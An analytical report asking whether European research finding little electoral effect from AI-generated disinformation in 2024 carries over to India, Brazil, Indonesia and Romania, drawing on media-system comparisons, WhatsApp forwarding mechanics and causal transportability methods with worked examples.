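# Do findings on AI and elections in Europe hold in India, Brazil, Indonesia and other media systems?

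## The question and the 2024 elections behind it

The 2024 elections were the first large round of national votes since generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request, became cheap and easy to use. The UN estimated that some 3.7 billion people in more than 70 countries were eligible to vote that year, according to Jones's Euronews article *How did misinformation and foreign interference shape the 'super year' of elections?* Many officials and technologists had expected fabricated videos and recordings to distort the results. By early 2025, the common view among researchers and journalists was that the effect had been much smaller than feared.

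The best-known evidence for that view comes from Europe. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, followed the UK, French and European Parliament elections through June and July 2024. They found fewer than thirty viral cases of AI-made disinformation across all three and concluded that such material had not meaningfully affected the results. IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024) kept to those three votes, but Gizmodo's *Deepfakes Barely Impacted 2024 Elections Because They Aren't Very Good, Research Finds* (2024) referred to elections "around the globe". This report tests the wider claim that what researchers found in Europe also holds in India, Brazil, Indonesia and other countries where news media, platforms, courts and election bodies work differently.

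The strength of the claim varies with its scope. Stockwell, in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, told a UK parliamentary committee in January 2025 that the institute had found no conclusive evidence of a meaningful effect on results "across 2024". That statement covers more than the three European elections, but it is weaker, because it is compatible with effects too small to detect. Brookings' *Are concerns about digital disinformation and elections overblown?* (2024) covers elections worldwide, but its conclusion is limited to foreign influence. *Don't Panic (Yet)*, by Simon and Altay (2025), makes the fullest case for scepticism and includes examples from India, South Africa, Bangladesh and Argentina. Simon and Altay accept the objection that most of their examples are Western, and they call the empirical record thin in some respects. Even so, BBC News Brasil presented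 Simon's argument to Brazilian readers in *Por que impacto da IA em eleições pode estar sendo exagerado* (2026), published in August 2026, about six weeks before Brazilians voted.

### The elections

Voters in the 27 EU member states elected the European Parliament on 6–9 June 2024. About 182 million of the roughly 360 million eligible voters took part. France, with about 49 million registered voters, elected its National Assembly in two rounds, on 30 June and 7 July. The UK, with about 48 million registered voters, held its general election on 4 July.

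India voted in stages from 19 April to 1 June 2024. It had about 968 million registered voters, well over twice the electorate for the European Parliament. Indonesia, with an electorate of about 204 million, chose a president and a parliament on a single day, 14 February 2024.

This report covers Brazilian elections in two years. Brazil held local elections on 6 and 27 October 2024, with about 156 million people registered, and a general election on 4 October 2026, with a presidential runoff on 25 October. Fonseca's (2026) figures for the runoff, in *Brazil Runoff Turnout 80.8%, Lula Ahead by 4.4 Million*, imply an electorate of more than 150 million.

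The three European votes do not represent all of Europe either. In December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence services pointed to a state actor behind the winner's social media campaign. The court acted on covert campaigning, not AI content as such, but Romanians have some of the same reasons as Indonesians to doubt that the findings apply to their country.

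### Terms

A deepfake is an image, recording or video, made or altered with AI, in which a real person appears to say or do something they did not. CIVICUS (2025), a global alliance of civil society groups, distinguishes deepfakes from cheapfakes, which need only splicing, mislabelling or similar low-tech methods. For example, old footage of a riot with a new caption is a cheapfake.

The definition of a deepfake does not require bad intent. If a party makes a video of its own leader greeting voters in a language the leader does not speak, the video is a deepfake even though the leader approved it. Some writers call such flattering, authorised material "softfakes". The number of deepfakes therefore does not measure how much deception took place, which matters most in countries where parties make many deepfakes themselves.

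Election interference means an attempt to distort how people vote, or whether they accept the result, through deception, intimidation or hidden sponsorship. It can be foreign or domestic, and covert, when the sponsor hides, or open, as when a candidate posts a fabricated video of an opponent from an official account. During the UK campaign, according to Stockwell, networks linked to the Russian government spread xenophobic AI-made images on Facebook pages, which is foreign and covert interference. The interference was domestic in Brazil in 2026, where both camps used AI avatars of invented political analysts, as Capoccia (2026) reported in *Le elezioni in Brasile sono sempre un laboratorio per la disinformazione* for the Italian fact-checker Facta. A party that openly publishes a labelled AI video of its own candidate is campaigning, not interfering.

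IPIE's *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025) lists 215 incidents from 2024. Candidates and parties produced 25% of them and foreign actors 20%, while 46% had no known source. A finding that foreign operations achieved little therefore doesn't cover most of these incidents.

The liar's dividend is the advantage someone gains by dismissing genuine evidence as AI-made. Randolf Carr and Paula Köhler, writing for the Munich Security Conference (2024), describe an Indian candidate who said that an audio clip of him criticising his own party was a deepfake, though independent fact-checkers found it authentic. This tactic works without anyone making AI content, so it won't show up in a tally of such content.

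### Three directions of doubt

Stockwell gives two main reasons for the lack of effect. AI-made falsehoods were few compared with those that politicians and influencers spread by ordinary means, and the people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with their message. Both reasons concern particular electorates at a particular time, so it is reasonable to ask whether they hold in India, Brazil or Indonesia, especially where much political news moves through private chats that outsiders cannot easily observe.

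One possibility is that AI does more harm to elections outside Europe than in it. Gondwe's *AI-Driven Disinformation and Political Influence on WhatsApp in South Africa's 2024 Elections* (2025) analysed 22,384 messages from 47 politically active WhatsApp groups and reported that deepfakes helped false political narratives spread. In Brazil's 2026 campaign, AI was used most often to make deepfakes of people endorsing candidates, some with millions of views, according to Verificado's *Cómo la inteligencia artificial está influyendo en la desinformación electoral en Brasil* (2026).

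But the effect could just as well be smaller, because AI adds little where misleading material is already plentiful. Cheapfakes were the main tool for spreading falsehoods in India's 2024 election, according to Tech Policy Press' *India's Experiments With AI in the 2024 Elections*. Simon and Altay argue that extra supply changes nothing unless there is unmet demand, and that anyone who wants a false story about an opponent can already find one. They also quote a study of the same South African election which found that voters saw very little AI-made content, most of it crude. That does not directly contradict Gondwe, since AI content can be rare across a country and still help spread a rumour among committed partisans. But even for a single election, it is not obvious whether the effect is larger or smaller.

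Simon and Altay also warn against the paternalistic assumption that people in the Global South are more gullible, though they grant that counterweights such as a free press are often less developed there. The strength of these counterweights needs checking country by country. Calabrese and Müller (2025), in *The Election Year 2024 and Tech Policy Around the World*, credit the EU's resilience partly to fact-checking, codes of conduct among parties and strong regulation, but also describe Brazil as a pioneer in rules on the political use of generative AI. They list direct messaging among the emerging risks that the EU itself should monitor.

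The third possibility is that people use AI for different things in different countries, so a study of deception would miss many of those uses. Carr and Köhler found more use of AI in Pakistan, Indonesia and India than in the European votes, and most of it was not meant to deceive. AI was used to show candidates speaking languages they do not know, deliver messages from a jailed politician and recreate dead politicians. Schneier on Security's *Indian Election Was Awash in Deepfakes* (2024) describes phone calls in which an AI imitation of a local representative discussed local issues with voters. It also describes party workers sending voters personalised videos about the government benefits they had received. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) argues that a focus on hostile deception hides these promotional and openly artificial uses. Counting viral fakes cannot show whether a personalised video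 about a voter's own benefits wins votes.

### From a piece of content to a result

AI content can change who wins an election only if someone produces it, people see it and pay attention, and it persuades them. Simon and Altay identify these steps as premises of the alarmist argument. Corrections may then undo some of the persuasion, and the remaining effect has to exceed the winning margin.

| Link | What has to happen | Studies that bear on it |
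| --- | --- | --- |
| Production | Someone makes the content | Interviews with campaign workers; incident counts |
| Circulation | It spreads through feeds, chats or broadcasts | Incident counts; samples of posts and messages |
| Exposure | Voters see it and take it in | Samples of messages that users hand over; experiments that cut people's app use |
| Change | Some of them alter a belief or a vote | Persuasion experiments; experiments that cut people's app use |
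| Correction | Fact-checkers, courts, platforms or rivals fail to undo the change | Correction experiments; case studies of institutions |
| Margin | The remaining change exceeds the gap between the candidates | Official results |

No kind of study covers the whole chain, and most cover one or two links. The Turing researchers mainly observed production and circulation, added what they knew about audiences, and inferred the rest. Their inference is sensible because content that hardly circulates cannot do much. But it depends on the later links working as expected, and they may work differently in another country.

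Simple arithmetic shows how the links combine. Suppose *V* people cast valid votes in a two-candidate race. A share *e* of them see some piece of AI content, a net share *s* of those who see it switch to the candidate it favours, and corrections win back a share *c* of the switchers. The content then moves

*V* × *e* × *s* × (1 − *c*)

votes. To change the winner this number has to exceed half the margin, because every switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. (Someone who stays at home moves the margin by only one vote, so content that merely discourages voting has to work on twice as many people.)

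An effect that is negligible in one contest could decide another, even with identical content and equally persuadable voters. In Brazil's 2026 runoff, Lula won 51.78% of the valid votes against 48.22% for Flávio Bolsonaro, a lead of about 4.4 million, according to Xinhua's *Lula re-elected Brazilian president in runoff* (2026). Reversing the result would have taken about 2.2 million voters switching from Lula to Bolsonaro, or 1.78% of valid votes. If a quarter of voters had seen a fabricated endorsement, a net 7% of those who saw it would have had to switch and not switch back before voting. In Moldova's October 2024 referendum on EU membership, 50.35% voted yes, so with the same exposure a net 1.4% would have been enough.

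Evidence on the other terms in Brazil includes a count by the fact-checking agency Lupa, which found 1,423 AI-made election posts between 16 August and the eve of the runoff, 54% of them without a label, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil Study Finds 1,423 AI Election Posts* (2026). That count measures circulation. Verificado's millions of views come closer to measuring exposure, although one person can account for many views. Neither figure measures *s*, the share of viewers who changed their vote, so the two cannot show whether the posts mattered.

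One shortcut is to compare election results with polls, without tracing the steps between AI use and votes. Using this method, Carr and Köhler find no clear sign that AI had swung an election by September 2024. Simon and Altay reason similarly that a mass effect would have shown up as a gap between polls and results. This reasoning holds for mass effects, but polls often miss by two points or more, so ordinary polling error could mask a shift of 1.78%, enough to change the outcome of the Brazilian runoff. Simon and Altay suitably limit their conclusion to ruling out strong, measurable effects, and they leave open the possibility of subtler ones.

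The chain also omits harms that don't depend on the election result. Stockwell describes deepfake pornography of female politicians in the UK, which could deter women from standing. International IDEA's *AI and Information Integrity* (2025) reports that demeaning AI content disproportionately affected female and LGBTQIA+ candidates in the 2024 elections in Brazil and Mexico. AI may therefore have harmed people even in elections where it changed no votes, and a finding of "no meaningful effect on results" doesn't cover those harms.

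Whether the European finding transfers therefore has to be asked separately for each link. Researchers call the formal version of this question transportability. A convincing fake probably costs about the same to make in London and Jakarta, because the software is the same. How far the fake spreads depends on local apps and habits, and how many people it persuades depends on what they already believe and whom they trust. The winning margin does not transfer at all, because it is specific to each election.

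## How media systems differ, and which differences could matter

A media system is a country's news outlets, platforms, audiences and rules, with their ties to parties and the state. Most academic comparison of media systems starts from a book about the West. Hallin and Mancini (2004), in *Comparing Media Systems*, compared eighteen countries of Western Europe and North America on four dimensions:

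- the structure of media markets, above all how many people read newspapers and which social classes they come from
- political parallelism, the degree to which outlets, journalists and audiences line up with parties or political camps
- journalistic professionalism, meaning that journalists share standards and can apply them without taking orders from owners or politicians
- the role of the state as owner, funder, regulator or censor

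They drew three models from the comparison. In the Polarized Pluralist model of southern Europe, newspapers have few readers and open political loyalties, and the state intervenes heavily. The Democratic Corporatist model of Germany and the Nordic countries combines a mass readership and a history of party newspapers with strong professional norms and independent public broadcasting. The Liberal model describes the US and, less neatly, the UK: private companies dominate and the state does less. (The UK fits badly because its newspapers are openly partisan and the BBC is so large.)

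Hallin and Mancini limited their study to Western countries partly because they knew those media systems best and could read the research on them. Comparing similar countries also kept the number of variables manageable. Readers elsewhere still kept asking which model their country belonged to. In *Comparing Media Systems Beyond the Western World* (2012), they answered that they had never meant the models as a universal classification, and that the models were "bound to the cases from which they were generalized".

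Contributors to the 2012 volume tried the framework on Brazil, South Africa, Russia, China and other countries. Poland fitted fairly well, about halfway between the Polarized Pluralist and Liberal models. South Africa fitted none of the three models, and the editors thought it would be silly to try fitting China to them. The four dimensions were more useful than the models, because researchers can ask what role the state plays in any country. But some dimensions needed rethinking. Political parallelism, for instance, assumes parties are stable enough for a newspaper to support one for many years. Jair Bolsonaro won Brazil's presidency in 2018 for one party, left it the next year and ran for re-election for another. A Brazilian outlet can be loyal to such a politician without having a lasting loyalty to any party.

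So we cannot tell whether European findings hold in India by assigning it to the Polarized Pluralist model and borrowing results from Italy. The 2012 volume has no chapter on India, and newer work often returns to the original sample. For example, *Comparing media systems in the digital age* (Wang and Sun, 2026) traces changes over time in the same 18 countries.

### Resilience to disinformation

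In *Resilience to Online Disinformation*, Humprecht, Esser and Van Aelst (2020) asked why people in some countries meet more false material online than people in others, a narrower question that is closer to the one here. They derived seven national conditions that should make a country resilient from earlier research, then tested whether these conditions predicted how many people in each country said they had come across completely made-up stories in the previous week. A negative coefficient means that a condition went with less reported exposure, as they had predicted.

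| Condition expected to help | How they measured it | Standardised coefficient | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Little populist communication | Populist parties' vote share and its change since 2008; content analysis of leaders' speeches | −0.10 | No |
| Low polarisation | Expert ratings of division in society and of how differently online outlets present major news | +0.30 | No |
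| Trust in news | Survey answers about news in general and the news people use themselves | −0.56 | Yes |
| Strong public broadcasting | Public television's audience share and public revenue | −0.16 | No |
| Shared audiences | Share of people using the most popular news source | +0.32 | No |
| Small online market | Number of internet users | −0.41 | Yes |
| Little news use on social media | Survey answers about getting and sharing news there | −0.62 | Yes |

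The expert ratings came from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project in which academics score countries on hundreds of questions. The survey answers came from the *Digital News Report*, an annual survey of online news users.

Humprecht and colleagues also grouped the countries by how similar they were on the seven conditions. Twelve formed a resilient group: Austria, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and the UK. Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain formed a polarised, more vulnerable group. The US, which has a huge market and weak public broadcasting, was in a group by itself and was the most vulnerable.

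The seven conditions together accounted for 83% of the variation in reported exposure, but a model with seven predictors and fewer than twenty countries will fit well rather easily. Trust, social media use and the outcome also came from the same survey. People who distrust the news may simply be quicker to call a story made up, so low trust could raise reported exposure without any extra disinformation. Humprecht and colleagues acknowledge the weakness of self-reports. When they replaced reported exposure with V-Dem's expert ratings of how much disinformation governments and parties spread, the explained share fell to 40%. The only significant predictors were then social media use and populism. Populism had not been significant before, and trust in news no longer was. The finding about social media use is the most robust of the seven because it held with both outcomes.

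The framework covers circulation and exposure in the chain from production to result. It does not measure whether disinformation changed anyone's vote.

The sample does not include India, Brazil or Indonesia, and it covers only 12 of the 27 EU member states. It leaves out France, whose election the Turing researchers studied, as well as Romania and the ten other formerly communist EU members in central and eastern Europe. The European finding therefore covers many countries whose resilience Humprecht and colleagues did not measure.

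Other researchers have since added countries, usually to answer different questions. Humprecht and another team widened the comparison of media systems to 30 countries in 2022 and added digital media to the original dimensions. Neff and Pickard (2021), in *Funding Democracy*, compared public broadcasters in 33 countries across every region and included India because of its size. They recorded funding, audience share and five formal safeguards of independence, such as multi-year budgets and a board that the government cannot appoint alone. They found five types, from state-run broadcasters in Botswana and Tunisia to well-funded, legally protected ones on the Democratic Corporatist pattern. Secure funding and independence were associated with healthier democracy, but they do not claim that one causes the other. They also admit that their safeguards reflect a mainly European idea of good regulation.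 The study measured the health of democracy, so it does not show whether a strong broadcaster limits the effect of a deepfake.

In 2025 *Disinformation Resilience in Backsliding Democracies* extended the resilience framework to Czechia, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia. It added two conditions, civil society and media capture, which is control of news outlets by a government or its business allies. It found that the relationship between trust in the media and resilience depended on the degree of capture. This makes sense because trust protects people only if the outlets they trust are reliable. If a government controls the main broadcaster, high trust can help spread the government's falsehoods. The same trust score is therefore different evidence about resilience in Germany than in a country with captured media.

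### How content moves on WhatsApp

The resilience framework treats social media as one category. On Facebook or TikTok, software ranks posts and can show a stranger's video to millions of people. In WhatsApp chats, messages appear in the order they arrive, and what people see depends on whom they know and which groups they belong to.

A typical political message starts when someone sends a text, image or video to a contact or a group. A group can have up to 1,024 members, and its administrators can allow only themselves to post. The sender can forward the message to up to five chats at a time. The copies carry a "Forwarded" label, and recipients can also forward them to up to five chats at a time, but only one of those can be a group. After a chain of five or more forwards, the label changes to "Forwarded many times" and users can forward the message to only one chat at a time.

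These limits slow people down without stopping them. A user can forward a message again as often as they like, or save a video and upload it as a new message, which removes the label. According to WhatsApp's own figures, the one-chat rule, introduced in April 2020, cut the number of highly forwarded messages by 70%, but this covers only messages that users passed on with the forward button.

The size of groups matters as much as the limits. Suppose a share *f* of the people who see a message pass it on, and each of them reaches *g* new people. The message keeps growing as long as

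*f* × *g* > 1.

For a message to keep spreading, more than 20% of recipients have to pass it on if each forward goes to five individuals. If each forward goes to a single group of 200, just over 0.5% is enough. (The real threshold is higher because groups overlap, so each forward reaches fewer new people.) The one-chat rule therefore does little to restrain someone who sends a rumour to one large group.

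WhatsApp encrypts chats end to end, so only the devices in a conversation can decrypt the messages. The company cannot scan them for deepfakes or attach a fact-check to a particular video, although it receives some recent messages when a user reports a chat. Outside researchers have even less access. They can join groups with public invitation links, ask users to donate their messages, or collect tips from the public, but each method misses most private conversation.

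WhatsApp communities link many groups under one set of administrators, who can send announcements to all of them. Channels are one-way feeds that a politician, party or news outlet can use to reach an unlimited number of followers. They are not end-to-end encrypted, and anyone can look them up. A study of public channels therefore covers the part of WhatsApp that most resembles ordinary social media. Telegram resembles social media even more, with groups of up to 200,000 members and large public channels.

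### Party networks in India

A party with enough groups of its own can spread a post without relying on the many unconnected people who choose to share it in most accounts of viral disinformation. India's ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) has built the best-known network of this kind on top of its existing local organisation. It assigns volunteers to individual polling stations, and some of them, known as *panna pramukhs* or "page chiefs", look after the voters on a single page of the electoral roll. These volunteers know people's names and can add their phone numbers to a local group. National and state media teams produce material and send it to district and local organisers, who post it in the groups they run.

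In 2018 Indian newspapers reported that the BJP planned three WhatsApp groups for each of about 927,000 polling stations. WhatsApp then allowed 256 members per group, so the planned groups had room for roughly 710 million people, though many groups were surely smaller and active supporters belong to several. During the 2024 campaign the news site Rest of World reported an estimate of at least 5 million BJP groups. Because the groups are private, nobody outside the party can check this total, and a count of groups would not show how many members read the messages.

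Still, the network changes what researchers have to look for. The Turing researchers counted *viral* cases of AI-made disinformation. A party that posts a video in thousands of its own groups may reach a large audience without any public post going viral, so the same count in India would miss that video. The network also carries much that isn't deceptive, such as greetings, local news and information about government benefits, and this may keep people in the groups until an election.

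### Six countries compared

The Reuters Institute (2025), a journalism research centre in Oxford, found in its 2025 survey for the *Digital News Report* that 46% of Indian respondents used WhatsApp for news and 43% trusted most news. The table gives the survey's figures for six countries, rounded to the nearest five percentage points. The press freedom ranks, out of 180 countries, are from the 2025 index by the campaign group Reporters Without Borders.

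| Country | Use WhatsApp for news | Trust most news | Public broadcasting | Press freedom rank | Examples of fact-checkers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Germany | about 15% | about 45% | ARD and ZDF; household levy; large audience | 11 | Correctiv, dpa |
| UK | about 10% | about 35% | BBC; licence fee; large audience | 20 | Full Fact, BBC Verify |
| Romania | about 25% | about 25% | TVR; state budget; small audience | 55 | Factual.ro, AFP's Romanian service |
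| India | about 45% | about 45% | Doordarshan and All India Radio; mainly government grants | 151 | BOOM, Alt News |
| Brazil | about 35% | about 40% | TV Brasil; federal budget; small audience | 63 | Lupa, Aos Fatos |
| Indonesia | about 45% | about 35% | TVRI and RRI; mainly state budget | 127 | Mafindo, the CekFakta alliance |

The survey covers only people who are online, so its figures are weak evidence about everyone else. This matters most in India. The Reuters Institute warns that its Indian sample consists mainly of English-speaking internet users, a small part of a country with 780 languages, and that the results understate the importance of television and print. The true share of Indian adults who get news on WhatsApp could be well below 45%. Comparisons with Germany, where nearly everyone is online and one language dominates, are therefore rough.

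Even so, the differences among the six countries do not always fall between Europe and the rest. Indian and Brazilian respondents trust the news about as much as Germans do, while British levels of trust are closer to Indonesia's than to Germany's. Romanians trust the news least. Brazil's press freedom rank is close to Romania's and far above India's. Romania also lacks the large, well-funded public broadcaster that Germany and the UK have. At least on these measures, Brazil might be a better guide than Germany to how Romania would cope with a wave of deepfakes.

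The messaging column separates the two sets of countries best, although Romania falls in between. WhatsApp is popular in Germany and the UK too, so the difference is in what people use it for. *Comparing the Platformization of News Media Systems* (2023), which drew on surveys in 46 countries, found a similar pattern across social platforms. Over 90% of internet users were on at least one, but the share who got news there varied widely.

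The fact-checking column lists names because no good comparative measure of capacity exists. All six countries have professional fact-checkers, but it is harder to establish how many claims they can check, in how many languages, and how many voters see the results. India's few large organisations have far more languages to cover than Germany's do.

### Where the differences enter the chain

Such differences matter only if they change a particular step between making a piece of content and moving a vote. (Selection diagrams, causal graphs that mark where two populations differ, require this kind of list.)

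Humprecht and colleagues argue that large markets attract people who fabricate stories for advertising revenue. They did find more reported exposure in larger markets, but the US was the only very large one in their data. India has more than twice as many internet users as the US, so applying their estimate there means extrapolating far beyond the countries they studied. It also means treating India as a single market, when a video in Tamil earns little from viewers who speak only Hindi. The BJP's network may give the party another reason to make AI content, because thousands of groups need a steady supply of material. That is plausible, but the number of groups is not evidence that the party makes AI content to supply them.

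The case for a difference in circulation is stronger. WhatsApp's rules are public and plainly differ from a ranked feed's. The rules are the same in Berlin and Delhi, but people and parties use WhatsApp groups differently. Researchers know about that use mostly from interviews, leaked material and small samples.

Exposure has the most survey data, but the data are easy to overinterpret. Someone who gets news on WhatsApp may be reading links from a national newspaper. In the 2025 survey, 53% of Indian respondents named WhatsApp as the biggest source of false or misleading information, the highest share in any country. This measures what people suspect about the app, not how much false material reached them or how much of it was made with AI.

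Much less is known about whether these differences affect persuasion. People may believe a video more readily when it comes from a cousin or a neighbour, as is often argued, but the sender probably shares their politics already, which leaves fewer votes to change. Strong partisans may be quicker to believe a fake that makes the other side look bad, but they are also the least likely to switch parties. A polarised country could therefore have more people who believe deepfakes and fewer who change their vote because of them. The resilience study measured neither belief nor votes, so it cannot settle this.

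Institutions should matter most in correcting false stories. In Germany or the UK, a broadcaster that supporters of every party watch may soon correct a false story that spreads online. A correction reaches a private group only if a member posts it, and that member may have to contradict friends or relatives. Cost can also keep people from reading corrections. Many Brazilian phone plans don't count WhatsApp use against the data allowance but charge for the rest of the web, so a user can watch a fake video for free but has to pay to open the article that debunks it.

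Audience figures and phone tariffs can be measured, but their effect on the correction of false claims is mostly assumed. In the resilience study, public broadcasting had no significant association with reported exposure, and the coefficient for shared audiences had the opposite sign to the one expected. In India, survey respondents trusted the public broadcasters more than most other outlets, but those broadcasters depend largely on government money in a country ranked 151st for press freedom. They could quickly correct a deepfake from an opposition party and ignore one that helps the government.

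## Formal conditions for carrying a finding to another country

Germany and India differ in dozens of ways, many of which probably don't change how a deepfake affects a voter. To carry a finding from one country to the other, a researcher has to decide which differences matter and how to correct for them. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out a general method for doing this. They start from an experiment in one population, the source, and ask what the same experiment would have found in another, the target, where researchers have only non-experimental data such as surveys.

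External validity is the broader term for whether a finding holds for other people, treatments, outcomes or settings. Findley, Kikuta and Denly's *External Validity* (2021) divides it into generalisability and transportability. Applying a result from a sample of German voters to all German voters requires generalisability, because the sample comes from that population. Applying it to Indian voters requires transportability, which is usually harder to establish.

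### Seeing and doing

Suppose a survey finds that people who have seen a certain deepfake are less likely to vote for the politician it attacks. The video may have put them off, or the politician's opponents may have shared it mostly among themselves, so that its viewers never meant to vote for him. The *do*-operator is a notation for distinguishing these possibilities. P(y | x) is the probability of outcome y among people who happened to see the video (x). P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y if someone showed the video to everyone, whatever their politics.

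The notation assumes a model in which each variable has its own equation, whose inputs are the variable's direct causes and some unexplained background factors. Here one equation determines whether a person sees the video, based partly on their party attachment. Another determines their vote intention, based on the video and party attachment. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (Hünermund and Bareinboim, 2019) explains do(x) as "wiping out" an equation. We replace the equation for seeing the video with "everyone sees it" and leave the rest alone. A randomised experiment does this physically by using a coin toss to decide who sees the video, so party attachment no longer affects who sees it.

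A causal graph is a drawing of the same model, with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. A missing arrow is also an assumption, since it means that one variable does not directly affect another.

### A selection diagram for Germany and India

To compare two populations, Pearl and Bareinboim draw one causal graph for both and add selection nodes, labelled S. They call the result a selection diagram. An arrow from S to a variable means that the mechanism behind that variable may differ between the populations. If a variable has no S arrow, the researcher is assuming that its mechanism is the same in both. If every variable had an S arrow, the populations would have no known mechanism in common, and an experiment in one could not be used to draw conclusions about the other.

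Take the question of whether seeing a political deepfake changes vote intention, with Germany as source and India as target. The diagram needs four variables:

- X, whether a person sees the video
- Y, whether they intend to vote for the politician it attacks
- Z, whether they get political news mainly from feeds and broadcasters or mainly from messaging groups
- A, how strongly they are attached to a party, which the researchers have not measured

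An arrow runs from X to Y, and Z and A each have arrows to both X and Y. An S arrow points to Z, because more Indians than Germans rely on messaging groups. Another points to X, because Indians and Germans may not be equally likely to come across a deepfake. No S arrow points to Y or A. Leaving out the S arrow to Y is the strongest assumption in the diagram. It means that a German and an Indian with the same news habits and the same party attachment respond to the video in the same way, apart from chance.

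To test for transportability, we delete every arrow into X, as the experiment does, and trace the remaining paths from S to Y. Pearl and Bareinboim call a set of variables S-admissible if holding it fixed blocks all of these paths. In this diagram, the only remaining path runs from S through Z to Y, and holding Z fixed blocks it. The arrow from S to X has been deleted, so it doesn't matter if Indians are more likely than Germans to see deepfakes. That difference changes how many people the video reaches, but not its effect on a person who sees it.

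(Adjusting for more variables is not always safer. If party attachment also affected where people get their news, Z would be a common effect of S and A. Holding it fixed would then create a link between the two and open a path from S through A to Y.)

### The transport formula

If Z is S-admissible and people have it before the treatment, the calculation is

P∗(y | do(x)) = Σz P(y | do(x), z) P∗(z)

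An asterisk marks the target population.

- P∗(y | do(x)) is the probability of outcome y in India if everyone there had exposure x. This is the unknown.
- P(y | do(x), z) is the same probability among Germans in group z, which comes from the experiment.
- P∗(z) is the share of Indians in group z, which comes from an Indian survey.
- Σz means adding up the products for all the groups.

The Indian average is the average across Indian groups, weighted by their size, and seeing the video does not move anyone between groups. Because Z is S-admissible, the probability for each group is the same in Germany and India, so the German one can be used. To get an effect, the researcher applies the formula with the video and without it, then subtracts the second result from the first.

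The following numbers are invented. Suppose that in a German experiment, the video lowers support for the politician by 1 percentage point among people who rely on feeds and broadcasters, and by 4 points among people who rely on messaging groups.

| Main source of political news | Effect in the German experiment | Share of Germans | Share of Indians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feeds and broadcasters | 1 point | 80% | 30% |
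| Messaging groups | 4 points | 20% | 70% |

The German average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6 points, and the Indian average is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.1 points. People with the same habits show the same effect in both countries, so the average nearly doubles only because a larger share of Indians belong to the group with the larger effect.

The 3.1-point drop in support is the effect if every Indian voter saw the video. In a real campaign only some voters would see it, and they would not be a random sample. If 30% of the people who rely on messaging groups see it and 10% of the others do, and those who see it respond like the rest of their group, support falls by 0.7 × 0.3 × 4 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.87 points across the electorate. About 24% of voters have then seen the video, and the average effect among them is 3.6 points. Multiplying overall exposure by the average effect of 3.1 would give 0.74,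 which is too low because people who rely on messaging groups are both more likely to see the video and more affected by it.

### Traits, proxies and steps in between

The formula does not work for every variable that differs between two places. Pearl and Bareinboim show why with three versions of an example in which researchers run an experiment in Los Angeles and want to know the effect in New York.

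In the simplest version, New Yorkers are older and age changes the effect, so researchers can reweight the results for each age group to match New York's age distribution, as with the news habits above.

Now suppose that nobody recorded age and Z is language proficiency, which goes with age but has no influence of its own on treatment or outcome. Proficiency differs between the cities. If that is only because New Yorkers learn the language earlier in life, and the two cities have the same age structure, the right calculation is to change nothing:

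P∗(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x))

Reweighting by proficiency would introduce an error. But if proficiency differs because New Yorkers are older, leaving the result unadjusted could be wrong. The data may look identical in both cases, so a researcher can choose between the calculations only by knowing what caused the difference. This is why Pearl and Bareinboim call transportability a causal rather than a statistical notion.

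In the remaining version, Z lies between treatment and outcome, like a marker in the blood that a drug changes and that in turn affects a disease. The calculation becomes

P∗(y | do(x)) = Σz P(y | do(x), z) P∗(z | x)

The weights P∗(z | x) are now the observed shares of New Yorkers with treatment x who have each marker level z. This works if the cities differ only in how the marker responds to the drug, and if nothing unmeasured affects both who takes the drug and the level of the marker.

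Belief is a step of this kind in the deepfake case, since a person may see the video, think it genuine and then turn against the politician. If Indians believed the video more often than Germans did, but belief affected votes in the same way in both countries, researchers could combine German results with Indian rates of belief to estimate the video's effect in India. Surveying Indians who had already seen the video might give a misleading rate, because distrust of the media could affect both who sees such videos and who believes them. Researchers could instead show the video to a random sample of Indians and ask only whether they thought it was genuine, which is much easier than measuring its effect on votes.

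Most real diagrams are more complicated. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) gives a procedure that finds a correct formula for any selection diagram if one exists. If the procedure fails, the researcher needs stronger assumptions or an experiment in the target country.

### How the estimate of 3.1 points could be wrong

The effect within each group may differ by country. Suppose Indians who rely on messaging groups have seen so many deepfakes that they discount this one, and the effect among them is 1 point instead of 4. The Indian average is then 1 point, which is lower than the German one. If instead they have rarely had reason to doubt a video and the effect among them is 8 points, the Indian average is 5.9. In either case an S arrow points directly at Y, and holding other variables fixed cannot block it. More German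 data would not help, so researchers would have to estimate the effect from Indian data, with an experiment or with a survey that measured everything that affects both exposure and votes.

An important moderator, a characteristic that changes the size or direction of the effect, may also be missing from the data. Suppose the video has no effect on people with a strong party attachment and lowers support by 5 points among everyone else, regardless of their news habits. In Germany, 80% of the people who rely on messaging groups have weak attachments, against 20% of the others. The average effect is then 4 points among people who rely on the groups and 1 point among the others, as the experiment found, so news habits look like the moderator but are only a proxy for party attachment. Suppose also that parties in India have filled the groups with their own supporters, and only 30% of the people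 who rely on them have weak attachments, against 20% of the others. The true Indian average is 0.7 × 0.3 × 5 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 5 = 1.35 points, which is much closer to the German figure of 1.6 than to the formula's estimate.

Slough and Tyson work through a similar case in *External Validity and Evidence Accumulation*. A treatment has an average effect of 0.60 in the sample and 0.68 in the population, and the difference comes from a moderator that researchers have not measured. They reweight by another trait that is correlated with the moderator in the sample. The adjusted estimate is 0.54 if the correlation is 0.5, and 0.48 if it is perfect. With any positive correlation, the adjustment moves the estimate further from the population effect than the raw result was.

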